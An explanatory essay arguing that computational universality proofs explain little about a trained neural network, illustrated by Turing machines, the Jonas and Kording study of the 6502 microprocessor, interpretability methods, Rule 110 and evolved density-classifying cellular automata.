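# What computational universality does and does not tell us about a trained neural network

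## What universality means and what it leaves open

A family of computing systems is computationally universal, or Turing complete, if for everything a computer can compute, some member of the family can compute it too, given enough memory and time. Ordinary programming languages are universal. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proved that many kinds of artificial neural network are as well, including, under certain assumptions, the transformers behind current language models.

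People also want to explain why a trained network gives the answers it does and to predict what it will do with new inputs. One line of argument holds that the universality proofs hardly help with this, even though they are exact and are about neural networks. On this view, the proofs concern what a family of networks could do with well-chosen weights, while explaining one network requires an account of its own internal states and how each leads to the next.

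### Turing machines

Alan Turing introduced his machines in 1936 to settle whether some general method can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is derivable. To prove that no such method exists, he first needed an exact definition of a method. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite rule table, an internal state and an unbounded tape that it reads and writes one square at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it by a finite set Q of states, a finite set Σ of symbols, a starting state s, and a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q. Given the current state and the symbol under the reading head, δ determines the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

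The encyclopedia's example of a machine that adds two numbers is small enough to follow by hand. It represents the number n by a row of n + 1 ones, so that 11 stands for 1 and 111 stands for 2, with a 0 between the two numbers. These are all its rules:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | (never happens) | write 0, go right, enter q2 |
| q2 | write 1, go right, enter q3 | write 1, go right, stay in q2 |
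| q3 | write 0, go right, enter q4 | write 1, go left, stay in q3 |
| q4 | (never happens) | write 0, go right, halt |

To compute 1 + 2, the machine starts on the leftmost 1 of 110111. In state q1 it erases that 1, which leaves 010111. In q2 it moves right to the gap and fills it, which gives 011111. In q3 it moves back to the left end, and in q4 it erases one more 1. The tape now holds 001111, and four ones stand for 3. The run takes eight steps.

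Some Turing machines never halt on some inputs, and the functions they compute have no values there. Mathematicians call a function partial if it may lack values in this way. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines a function as computable if there is a Turing machine that computes it. This definition puts no limit on time or tape, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

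The adding machine can only add. Turing also designed a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine if someone writes that machine's rules on its tape. He coded the rules in letters (state q3 becomes DAAA, symbol S1 becomes DC) and divided the tape into two regions, one for the coded rules and one for a running record of the imitated machine's tape, head position and state. In each cycle, the universal machine looks up the rule that matches the latest entry in the record and writes the next entry. Its own rule table never changes. Someone who knew that table would know how the machine looks up rules and copies symbols, but not whether it was adding numbers or playing chess, because that depends on what is on the tape.

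### A property of the class

Grabmayer (2025), in *Comparing the Computational Power of Models of Computation*, gives a formal definition. A model of computation is a class of machines, each with a way of coding inputs, a set of configurations, a rule for passing from one configuration to the next and a way of reading off outputs. The functions that the class 𝓜 computes are those that at least one machine in it computes:

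F(𝓜) = { f : there is an M in 𝓜 such that M computes f }

A class of machines is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, the class contains a machine that simulates it, up to a translation of inputs and outputs. So for every computable partial function, some machine in the class computes that function. Grabmayer requires the translations to be computable. An unrestricted translation could do the hard part of the computation itself.

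The definition requires the class to contain a machine for each computable function, but it doesn't require any particular machine to compute anything useful. A Turing-complete class of neural networks will normally also contain the network whose weights are all zero, which gives the same output for every input. A trained network is one member of its class, with fixed weights, and the universality theorem is consistent with it being the all-zero network or one that plays chess perfectly.

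A proof that a fixed language model is universal would establish that for every computable function, *some* prompt makes the model compute it. We would still have to find out what the model does with the prompts that people write. This is true even though a language model is arguably more like the universal machine than the adding machine, since people program it by writing prompts.

Theorems about what a class *cannot* do are another matter. If no member of a class computes a certain function, the trained network does not compute it either, because the trained network is a member. The expressivity of an architecture is the set of functions that it can compute under some choice of weights, and this set is a ceiling for every network with that architecture. A low ceiling is informative. A proof of universality puts the ceiling as high as it will go, so that among computable functions it excludes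 nothing. (Some writers use the word differently. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, mean by expressivity the processes and structures that a formalism can represent, and on their usage two formalisms can compute the same functions and differ in expressivity.)

Universality is also very common. The catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists systems that turned out to be universal though nobody designed them for computing, including the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, PowerPoint animations (with a user who clicks on whatever is active) and the single processor instruction that copies data from one place to another. It concludes that designers have to work to keep universality out. If slide shows and neural networks are both universal, universality can hardly explain the abilities of neural networks.

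### Neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A ReLU unit with two inputs a and b, both weights equal to 1 and a constant of −1, outputs max(0, a + b − 1). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this unit computes logical AND, since it outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With other weights, it computes a different function.

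*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) explains that a network's architecture and weights together determine its input-output function, and that the weights almost always come from a learning algorithm. During training, an optimiser program measures the network's error on a set of examples, changes all the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. The examples directly constrain only the outputs, not the values computed between input and output, so two training runs from different random starting points can produce networks that agree on every example but differ in these intermediate values.

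A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each step. The update is h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), where h is the hidden state, x is the current input, and F uses the same weights every time. F resembles the rule table of a Turing machine, which determines what happens next from the current state and symbol. But the hidden state has a fixed length, so a proof that such a network is universal has to show how the hidden state can store an unbounded tape.

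A transformer processes all positions of a text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions, and further units then transform the result at each position separately. The fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps one pass can perform. A transformer language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and adds each new token to its input. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reviews known results showing that networks with bounded depth or memory are not universal, but that a transformer becomes universal if it runs its layer in a loop with a large enough context, or if it can write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

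In a constructed network, a person or compiler sets the weights to carry out a known algorithm instead of training them. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes software that takes the rule table of any Turing machine and sets a network's weights so that one pass through the network performs one step of the machine. The part of the network that represents the rule table has one hidden unit for each pair of state and symbol, so the adding machine above, with four states and two symbols, needs at most eight. Constructed networks matter here because many universality proofs work by building one.

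### Four questions and a list of three numbers

Four questions about a neural network are easily confused: what networks of its class can compute, which function this network computes, what algorithm it uses, and which physical parts carry out that algorithm. An algorithm is a sequence of steps that leads from the input to the output. A mechanism is the set of parts and states inside a particular system that carry out its algorithm.

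Sorting makes the difference visible. Take the list 3, 1, 2 and two procedures that put it in ascending order. The first goes along the list from left to right and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. It swaps 3 with 1, then 3 with 2:

3, 1, 2 → 1, 3, 2 → 1, 2, 3

The second looks for the largest number, swaps it into last place, and then does the same with what remains. It swaps 3 with 2, then 2 with 1:

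3, 1, 2 → 2, 1, 3 → 1, 2, 3

Both procedures compute the same function, so their final outputs match on lists of any length. Their intermediate states differ, and so do the predictions one can make from those states. If a power cut stops each procedure after a single swap, the first leaves 1, 3, 2 and the second leaves 2, 1, 3.

Even the intermediate states on one input do not identify an algorithm. A third procedure swaps the *smallest* number into first place and then does the same with the rest. On 3, 1, 2 it passes through exactly the same states as the neighbour-swapping procedure. On 3, 2, 1 it finishes in one swap, while the neighbour-swapping procedure needs three, passing through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3.

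Any of the three could run on a silicon chip or be carried out by a person moving numbered cards about on a table, which is a difference of mechanism. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction famous. He separated three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries out the algorithm. Marr's levels cover the last three of the four questions but not the first, about the class, which is where Turing completeness belongs.

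Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, doubts that the levels can be separated so cleanly. He imagines two systems that compute the same function, deciding whether an approaching object is friend or foe. One needs less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes. They are equivalent under computability theory, but a foe could reach the slow one before it finishes. Eliasmith concludes that equivalence between Turing machines is uninformative about minds, because what a physical system does in the time it has depends on how it is built. His objection applies even more strongly to reasoning from computability alone, which leaves out time altogether.

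### The argument

In numbered form the argument runs as follows.

1. A proof of Turing completeness establishes that for every computable function some member of a class computes it.
2. A trained network is one member of its class, and an optimiser has already fixed its weights.
3. The proof therefore leaves open which function this network computes.
4. Even when that function is known, many algorithms compute it, and many mechanisms can carry out each of those algorithms.
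5. To explain how the network reaches its answers, or to predict it with any confidence on inputs nobody has tested, one has to know something about its algorithm and mechanism.
6. So the proof contributes almost nothing to an explanation of this network.

Steps 1 to 3 need only the definitions. Computability theory supports step 4. Turing machines and the rival formalisms of Turing's time capture the same functions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this equivalence concerns what can be computed, not how. The argument depends more on step 5. It has little force for someone who wants only a working tool and may be content to test it on many inputs.

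The idea behind steps 5 and 6 predates current networks. Aaron Sloman (1996) argued in *Beyond Turing Equivalence* that the only well-defined notion of computation, whatever a Turing machine or an equivalent device can generate, is too general to explain intelligence. Many computations involve nothing mental, and some are merely abstract structures in which nothing happens. He wanted instead a theory-based classification of architectures and mechanisms, starting with systems whose sub-states vary independently, act on one another and play different causal roles.

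Sloman (2002), in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, added a historical argument. He held that computers descend from two lines of machinery, one for automating physical processes and one for operating on abstract objects such as numbers, and that most of the features of computers that matter for AI have nothing to do with Turing machines. In slides for a 2003 talk, *The Irrelevance of Turing machines to AI*, he gave his main reason. He saw no grounds for believing that humans and other animals have the generality of a universal machine, and he thought a single-process model was little help with systems in which many processes run at once and interact. Sloman was writing about minds and AI as a whole, so applying his argument to trained networks extends it, though the extension seems fair. Step 2 gives it a firmer footing than he had, because a trained network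 is without doubt a single, fully specified member of a class.

There is no one true framework for describing computation, because many formalisms are equally powerful, as Turing's successors discovered. But which procedure a machine follows is a separate question. For example, a machine might sort a list by swapping neighbours or by moving the largest number to the end. Every Turing-complete language can express both procedures, but the machine is using only one of them.

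People who make this argument often also claim that trained networks remain hard to explain because nobody has a dynamical theory of them. A dynamical theory describes which internal states matter and how each leads to the next, in less detail than a description of single units but more than a description of input and output. That claim does not follow from the six steps. If the steps are sound, universality cannot explain trained networks, but what can explain them remains open. A dynamical theory might, or a good description of their parts or training data might do as well. We can find out only by studying actual systems.

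### A different theorem with the same gap

The universal approximation theorem is a separate result from Turing completeness, though people often mention them together. In its standard form, it says that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and any margin of error above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output stays within that margin of the function everywhere on the domain. The network may have to be very large. It takes a fixed number of inputs and has no loop or tape, while a Turing machine has to handle inputs of every length with one finite table. The theorem places no restriction on the network's output outside the domain. Like Turing completeness, it is an existence result. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says it guarantees "the theoretical existence" of a suitable network. The theorem leaves open whether training finds that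 network, and how the network that training does find arrives at its values. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) goes further and describes how to build a network by writing a computable function, at least approximately, as a circuit of elementary operations, then replacing each operation with a small ReLU network that does the same thing. Two different circuits for the same function yield two different networks, as in step 4.

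### Three inferences to test

The fact that a kind of network is universal does not imply that a particular trained network of that kind can do a given task, that it works like a program, or that nobody can understand it.

A proof that some setting of an architecture's weights can perform a computation does not show that a particular trained network can perform it. In *Neural Computers*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained video models to behave like a computer: given a prompt and a first picture of the screen, the model draws what the screen would show next. The model scored 4% on their probes of symbolic computation. Reprompting raised the score to 83% without changing the network, and they interpret this as evidence that such models are good at rendering and at following instructions in the prompt, rather than at reasoning natively. Nobody could have derived either score from a theorem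 about the architecture. Turing completeness is one of four conditions that Zhuge and colleagues set for a finished neural computer. Two others are that people can program it and that its behaviour stays the same until somebody reprograms it.

The networks constructed in universality proofs run programs that their builders put into them. In the networks of *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, every weight has a known purpose, which the paper credits to the method of construction, not to later analysis. An optimiser sets a trained network's weights without such a plan. Some philosophers even doubt that everything neural networks do should be called computation. *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* argues that some networks compute as digital computers do, some compute in a non-classical way, and others, perhaps including brains, do not compute at all.

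The pessimistic inference draws loosely on a real theorem, which says that no general method can answer every question about the long-run behaviour of every member of a Turing-complete class. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* describes a practical consequence. People who design a programming language without universality may be able to prove that every program in it terminates or stays within a fixed memory budget, but they lose such blanket guarantees if the language is universal. Some individual programs can still be understood. The adding machine belongs to the class for which Turing proved his impossibility result, yet a table of four rows is enough to explain why it halts with the right answer for every pair of numbers.

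## A microprocessor recorded in full and still not explained

The MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975, has 3,510 switching transistors, but engineers understand it as thoroughly as the adding machine with its four rules, so researchers can use it to test methods of explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a simulated 6502 as if it were a brain and applied the standard data analyses of neuroscience to see whether they would lead to the explanation engineers already had.

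The 6502 is a general-purpose processor. It can run any program that fits in its memory, and with unlimited memory it would be universal. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the chip's packaging in sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon, reconstructed the wiring and built a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to simulate ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation was too slow to play and had no working controls, so the chip only started each game up.

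Textbooks explain such a chip as a repeating cycle. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch parts of the chip on or off, and executes it. It keeps intermediate results in registers, which hold eight bits each. If the instruction is to add two registers, the decoder connects them to the arithmetic unit, which adds them and stores the sum. A clock synchronizes the parts. This account is a dynamical theory whose relevant states are the contents of the registers and the current instruction. Explaining a particular game also requires its program, which is stored in memory outside the chip.

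### The analyses

Jonas and Kording had already studied the chip's wiring in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). Their algorithm sorted the transistors around three of the registers into groups by position and connections. One group contained the transistors that store bits, another contained those that control the transfer of data between the registers and a shared data line, and two more consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. These groups match real roles in the chip, and of all the analyses this one came closest to the engineers' concepts. But Jonas and Kording needed the original schematics to recognise what the groups were, and the groups do not show the order in which anything happens.

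Next they damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. In 1,565 cases all three games did, and in 1,560 cases none did. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for just one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors carry out small operations such as adding two bits, so none is specific to *Donkey Kong*, even if damaging it stops only that game. Presumably that game's start-up code needed an operation that the others did not. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that the part was dedicated to one game. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells an older joke about this method, in which a biologist tries to understand radios by snipping one transistor out of each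 of a hundred sets and listening for a buzz.

Neuroscientists also look for cells that are tuned to some feature of the outside world, meaning that their activity depends on it. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before the chip output a pixel, and compared this count with the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five shown in the paper have no direct connection with it. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the chip's workload changed between stages of the game.

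*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* also examines how 64 transistors switched together during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, as would be expected if the transistors acted independently, but shuffling the data to simulate independence produced patterns across the whole set that were very different from the recorded ones. Recordings from real neurons often show the same combination of weak pairwise correlation and strong overall coordination. In the chip, this combination comes from simple switches wired together and is equally compatible with many different programs.

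Activity averaged within regions of the chip resembled recordings from brain tissue. Different regions had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, which some neuroscientists take as a sign that a system is at a critical point. Jonas and Kording regard the rhythms as by-products of the computation. A repeating loop of instructions will produce a rhythm whatever the loop computes.

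The regional signals also allowed a test of directed influence called Granger causality. One signal Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. The test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results, and that the decoder affects the status bits. But it also showed one half of the decoder communicating with the other during *Donkey Kong*, although the halves decode independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Even a flawless diagram of these influences would not show what the regions send one another.

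The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximated the recording, arranged as a matrix X, by the product of two much smaller matrices, W and H, with no negative entries. This describes each transistor's activity as a mixture of a few shared signals. The analysis used six shared signals, because that number gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals that engineers know to be important. One of the six followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it.

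The clock and the read-write signal are both part of the textbook explanation, so this was a partial success. But it depended on the list of 25, without which the analyst would have only six unlabeled curves. The read-write signal also shows only when the chip reads from memory, not what it reads or what it does with the data.

### Why the data were not enough

The same chip with the same wiring ran all three games, so nobody could have used the fact that it was general-purpose to predict a single frame or to tell which game was running. The recordings did have visibly different periodicities from game to game. An observer with labelled examples could probably have learned to tell them apart, but that would not have revealed the rules of *Donkey Kong*.

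Binary arithmetic shows why single transistors were so uninformative. Suppose a program adds 1 to a register. If the register holds 3, 011 becomes 100 and three bits change. If it holds 4, 100 becomes 101 and only one bit changes. The chip executes the same instruction both times, but different transistors switch. Someone who follows the transistors separately sees two unrelated events, and would have to read the bits together as a number to see that both add 1. Registers and instructions are useful concepts because they group states that look different at the level of individual transistors.

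Given the program, the simulator predicts everything the chip will do, because it contains the complete rules by which each state of the transistors leads to the next. In one sense, then, the dynamics were known from the start. But there was still no coarser description that would let a person follow the computation and predict, without running the simulation, what a changed instruction would do.

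*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies the 6502 study to AI systems, concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures play which roles. Jonas and Kording say much the same, noting that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. They also think that a correct guess about the structure would be fairly easy to test, but that there are far too many possible guesses for a brain. Their results show that several popular analyses did not arrive at registers from the data, even with every transistor recorded and no noise, but do not prove that no analysis could have.

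Another advantage of a chip is that its designers put the registers there. According to Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describing a chip module by module might satisfy an engineer, but nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised by such a hierarchy. The same doubt applies to trained networks. The 6502 shows that an intermediate level of description can provide most of the explanation when one exists, but it doesn't show that every network has one.

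### Is a chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience told him he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications, while evolution shaped the brain over millions of years. Brains vary in their responses, rewire themselves as they learn and have spare circuits that take over when others fail. A chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in the brain, as Sejnowski put it, the software is the hardware.

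Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but don't think they vindicate the methods. They seem right on several points. The chip is deterministic, has one kind of transistor and allows any experiment, so it ought to be the easier case. Spare circuits make damage *harder* to interpret, since a part can be important even if losing it has no visible effect.

The separation of software from hardware is a better objection, especially for trained networks. No study of the 6502's wiring could uncover *Donkey Kong*, because the game is stored elsewhere. A network's weights contain what it has learned, though a language model also depends on its prompt. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's essay with a 2026 update, offers a possible explanation, based on a related difference, for why researchers who examine single units in language models, or switch parts of them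 off, find far more interpretable patterns than Jonas and Kording found in the chip. Engineers deliberately separate a computer's layers so that game designers can ignore transistors and the same software can run on different devices. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, without such boundaries, and the essay suggests that this ties the internal states more closely to the things the network deals with.

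The essay offers this as a guess, and it is plausible. It would be more convincing if someone had run matching tests on both kinds of system and scored them the same way. The essay also concedes that finding internal variables and using them to steer behaviour falls well short of the precise account engineers can give of a processor.

Another objection is that Jonas and Kording applied their methods badly. They describe their study as a test of "naïve use". They sorted the tuning curves by eye, used a linear method on parts that behave nonlinearly, and recorded only the start-up of three games. They would have preferred to damage the chip while it repeated a single operation, such as the same sum. The failure therefore shows less than it might, because a careful experimenter who controlled the program could learn more. But choosing a program that only adds already requires some idea that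 the chip contains an adder.

### Better tests of cause and effect

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the simulated 6502 and tried to infer which transistors influence which from recordings alone. To find the true links, they disturbed each transistor with a distinct pattern of activity and noted which others changed within half a clock tick. They then trained a transformer on pairs of recordings from one half of the chip during *Donkey Kong* and tested it on the other half. Its average precision, where 1 is perfect, was 0.48, against 0.13 for Granger causality. Without further training, it scored 0.44 on *Pitfall* and 0.49 on *Space Invaders*. These are large improvements because true links are rare (about 300 among 36,000 pairs in one stretch of the recording).

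A better method therefore recovers more of the causal structure, but it needed thousands of known answers to learn from, and its output is a list of links. The links also changed over the run. When Wang and Kording disturbed transistor 452 at one point, many other transistors changed, but when they disturbed it at two earlier points, few or none did. They suspect the graphics chip connected to the processor is partly responsible. A fixed map of influences would hide this variation, and so would any explanation that ignored what the hardware was doing at the time.

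Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, responded to the damage experiment by testing a system that nobody had designed, a small neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm to play *Space Invaders*. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play. Removing single units and cutting single connections gave contradictory results. Removing a unit labelled 0 made little difference, yet cutting only that unit's connection to itself did more harm than any other single cut. Presumably the unit kept sending signals after the cut, but they were wrong.

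Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed units in many combinations and averaged the difference each unit made, a measure known as its Shapley value. By this measure, unit 0 was the most important. Single lesions can therefore mislead in an evolved network too, so the problem in the 6502 study was not only that the chip was designed. Combined lesions rank the parts better, but Fakhar and Hilgetag still had to examine how the network worked to find out what unit 0 was for. They found two units that inhibit themselves and each other.

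*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes using data from stroke patients as an external standard for studies of language models, on the grounds that brain damage shows which computations are necessary, while activity shows only which regions are engaged. That is an advantage over correlation. But 1,560 of the 6502's transistors were necessary for every game, and we cannot tell from this which of them belong to the clock and which to the adder.

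In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for trained networks, between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. They add that information may be readable from a network's internal states even if the network never uses it, and that when researchers disable part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate. They propose stating what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting which quantities a disturbance should change and which it should leave alone. For example, if a certain wire in the 6502's adder carries a 1 into the column worth 4, forcing the wire on should make the sum exactly 4 too large whenever there was nothing to carry, which researchers could not confirm by checking only whether *Donkey Kong* starts.

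Researchers now also test interpretability methods on language models in which they have planted a peculiarity, so that they know the right answer in advance, as with the 6502. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the results depend strongly on how the peculiarity was trained into the model. One method it examines, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into a large set of features. The test uses prompts unrelated to the peculiarity and measures how many of the active features are related to it. If the results vary with the training recipe, a method that succeeds on one planted model may fail on another with the same peculiarity, or on a model that acquired it by accident.

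## A cellular automaton that is universal and one that is understood

Engineers put registers into the 6502, so we cannot use the chip to test whether a system that nobody designed also has a useful level of description between its parts and its behaviour. Cellular automata are simpler and allow a better test. A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, all the cells update together, and the same table gives each cell's new value from its old value and those of a few neighbours. One of these automata, Rule 110, is provably universal. Another was found by an automated search, and researchers have explained in detail how it solves a counting problem.

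### Rule 110

In Rule 110, a cell's next value depends on the cell itself and one neighbour on each side. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so the whole table has eight entries:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new values, read as the binary number 01101110, give 110, and Stephen Wolfram numbered all 256 automata of this size in the same way. In words, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays as it is. Here are three steps from a single 1 (a black cell, in the usual pictures) in an endless row of 0s:

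| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

At each step, the 0 just left of the pattern turns into a 1. At step 3, the middle one of three 1s also turns into a 0, because it has a 1 on each side. Over many more steps, much of the row settles into a background that repeats every 14 cells and every 7 steps, and small patterns called gliders move across this background at constant speeds and collide.

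Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, and Matthew Cook published a proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). Cook had worked on the proof as Wolfram's assistant. According to the online edition of Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, Cook decided after a few months that nobody would ever prove the conjecture, but Wolfram insisted that he go on. Cook succeeded in 1994 with the help of a computer-aided design system he had written for arranging structures in Rule 110.

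The proof uses gliders to carry out a cyclic tag system, a very simple kind of computer. A cyclic tag system has a tape of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of words that it cycles through in order. At each step it removes the first symbol from the tape. If the symbol was Y, it adds the current word to the end of the tape, and if it was N, it adds nothing. With the list YN, N and a tape that holds only Y, the first step removes the Y and adds YN. The second removes the Y and adds N, which leaves NN. Two more steps empty the tape. Cyclic tag systems with longer lists can imitate any Turing machine.

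Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a complete procedure for translating a Turing machine and its tape into a starting row for Rule 110. The middle of the row contains groups of gliders that represent the symbols on the tape. A pattern repeating forever to the right supplies the list of words, and one repeating forever to the left supplies a regular stream of gliders that fix newly added symbols in place. The gaps between gliders carry information. Wolfram Science's *The Rule 110 Cellular Automaton* shows two objects made of the same four structures that differ only in their spacing. To get the timing right, Cook makes the length of every word a multiple of six, because otherwise later collisions go wrong, and spaces the gliders on the left widely enough that they don't hit finished symbols.

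So the theorem is about carefully prepared starting rows. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, these rows need two different patterns that extend forever in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether Rule 110 is universal from a finite pattern in a row of 0s. The run above starts from a single 1, which is a finite pattern, so the theorem does not cover it. As with *Donkey Kong* on the 6502, the program is stored outside the fixed rule, here in the starting row.

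Cook's proof explains certain runs in terms of gliders and collisions rather than single cells. Richard (2008) proved the result again using a formal theory of particles and collisions, which avoided much of the long case-by-case checking in Cook's proof. But someone can know that Rule 110 is universal without knowing anything about gliders.

### An automaton that counts

Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das say in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* that universality constructions give little insight into what cellular automata can do in practice. They wanted to learn how a row of simple cells can solve a problem using the patterns it forms naturally. They chose a task called density classification, in which the cells form a ring and each starts as 0 or 1. Within 2N steps, all N cells should take whichever value was more common at the start and keep it.

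An ordinary program would count the 1s. A cellular automaton has no central memory, and each cell has access only to its neighbours, yet all the cells must reach the same answer about the whole ring. Crutchfield and colleagues tested all 256 automata of the same size as Rule 110, and the best classified about half of random rings correctly, no better than a rule that turns every cell to 0. This result is consistent with Cook's theorem, because Rule 110 can run a counting program if somebody encodes the program and its data as gliders, but it does not count when applied directly to the data.

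They therefore used larger neighbourhoods of seven cells. Such a table has 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible tables. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution. It started from 100 random tables and scored each by the share of 100 random rings of 149 cells that it classified correctly. It kept the best 20, made 80 new ones by splicing pairs of these together and flipping a few entries, and repeated the process for 100 generations. As in training a neural network, the score depended only on the final answers, and nobody specified how to reach them.

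In 11 of 300 runs, the search ended with rules that give nearly every ring the same answer. In 280, it found rules that give one answer unless the ring contains a long enough block of the other value, which then expands to fill the ring. The remaining nine runs found more interesting rules. The table compares examples of these with other rules, tested on rings in which every cell was 0 or 1 with equal probability. These rings are the hardest cases because they contain nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

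| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell copies its local majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same answer for almost every ring | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expands long blocks | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Rule A, from the nine runs | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Rule B, from the nine runs | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |
| Found by genetic programming | 82.8% | 76.5% | 72.3% |
| Found by a search that also adapted the test rings | 86.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

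Local majority voting fails completely because it produces solid blocks of 0s and 1s that sit side by side forever. Block expansion works at 149 cells but hardly at all at 999, since a long ring will probably contain a long block by chance whichever value is in the majority. An older rule by Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin, designed for a different purpose, behaves much like Rule A. It scores lower than the best rule in the table on 149 cells but loses less accuracy as the ring grows. *Gene Expression Programming* reports that two more evolved rules reach about 82.5% accuracy and beat every rule written by hand. Mathematicians have proved that no two-state automaton with a finite neighbourhood classifies rings of every size correctly, and this theorem, unlike a universality theorem, gives us information about each particular rule.

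### How the rule decides

Rule A is fully specified by its 128 table entries, but they are little help in explaining how it classifies a ring. Crutchfield and colleagues compare this with explaining how a pocket calculator takes square roots by following the electrons in its silicon. They looked instead for domains, which are regions with a regular pattern that the rule preserves from one step to the next. Rule A has three: all 0s, all 1s, and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s. When they removed these regions from the picture of a run, only the boundaries between them remained. The boundaries move at fixed speeds, like particles:

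| Boundary | Left of it | Right of it | Speed in cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1s | 0s | 0 |
| γ | 0s | checkerboard | 1, leftward |
| μ | checkerboard | 1s | 1, rightward |
| η | 1s | checkerboard | 3, rightward |
| δ | checkerboard | 0s | 3, leftward |

A sixth boundary, with 0s on the left and 1s on the right, immediately splits into a γ and a μ, and a checkerboard grows between them. When γ hits β, they become η. When μ hits β, they become δ. If η catches up with μ, both disappear and leave only 1s. If δ catches up with γ, both disappear and leave only 0s.

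These facts are enough to work out a run by hand. Suppose a ring of 149 cells has settled into a block of 60 zeros with a block of 89 ones to its right. The border between them splits into γ, which moves left through the zeros, and μ, which moves right through the ones at the same speed. Because the block of zeros is shorter, γ reaches its far end first, after 60 steps. There it hits β and becomes η, which starts 120 cells behind μ and gains two cells per step. η catches μ after another 60 steps, leaving the whole ring as ones. If the block sizes were swapped, μ would arrive first and the ring would end as all zeros. The automaton thus compares the two lengths by which signal arrives first, without any cell storing a count.

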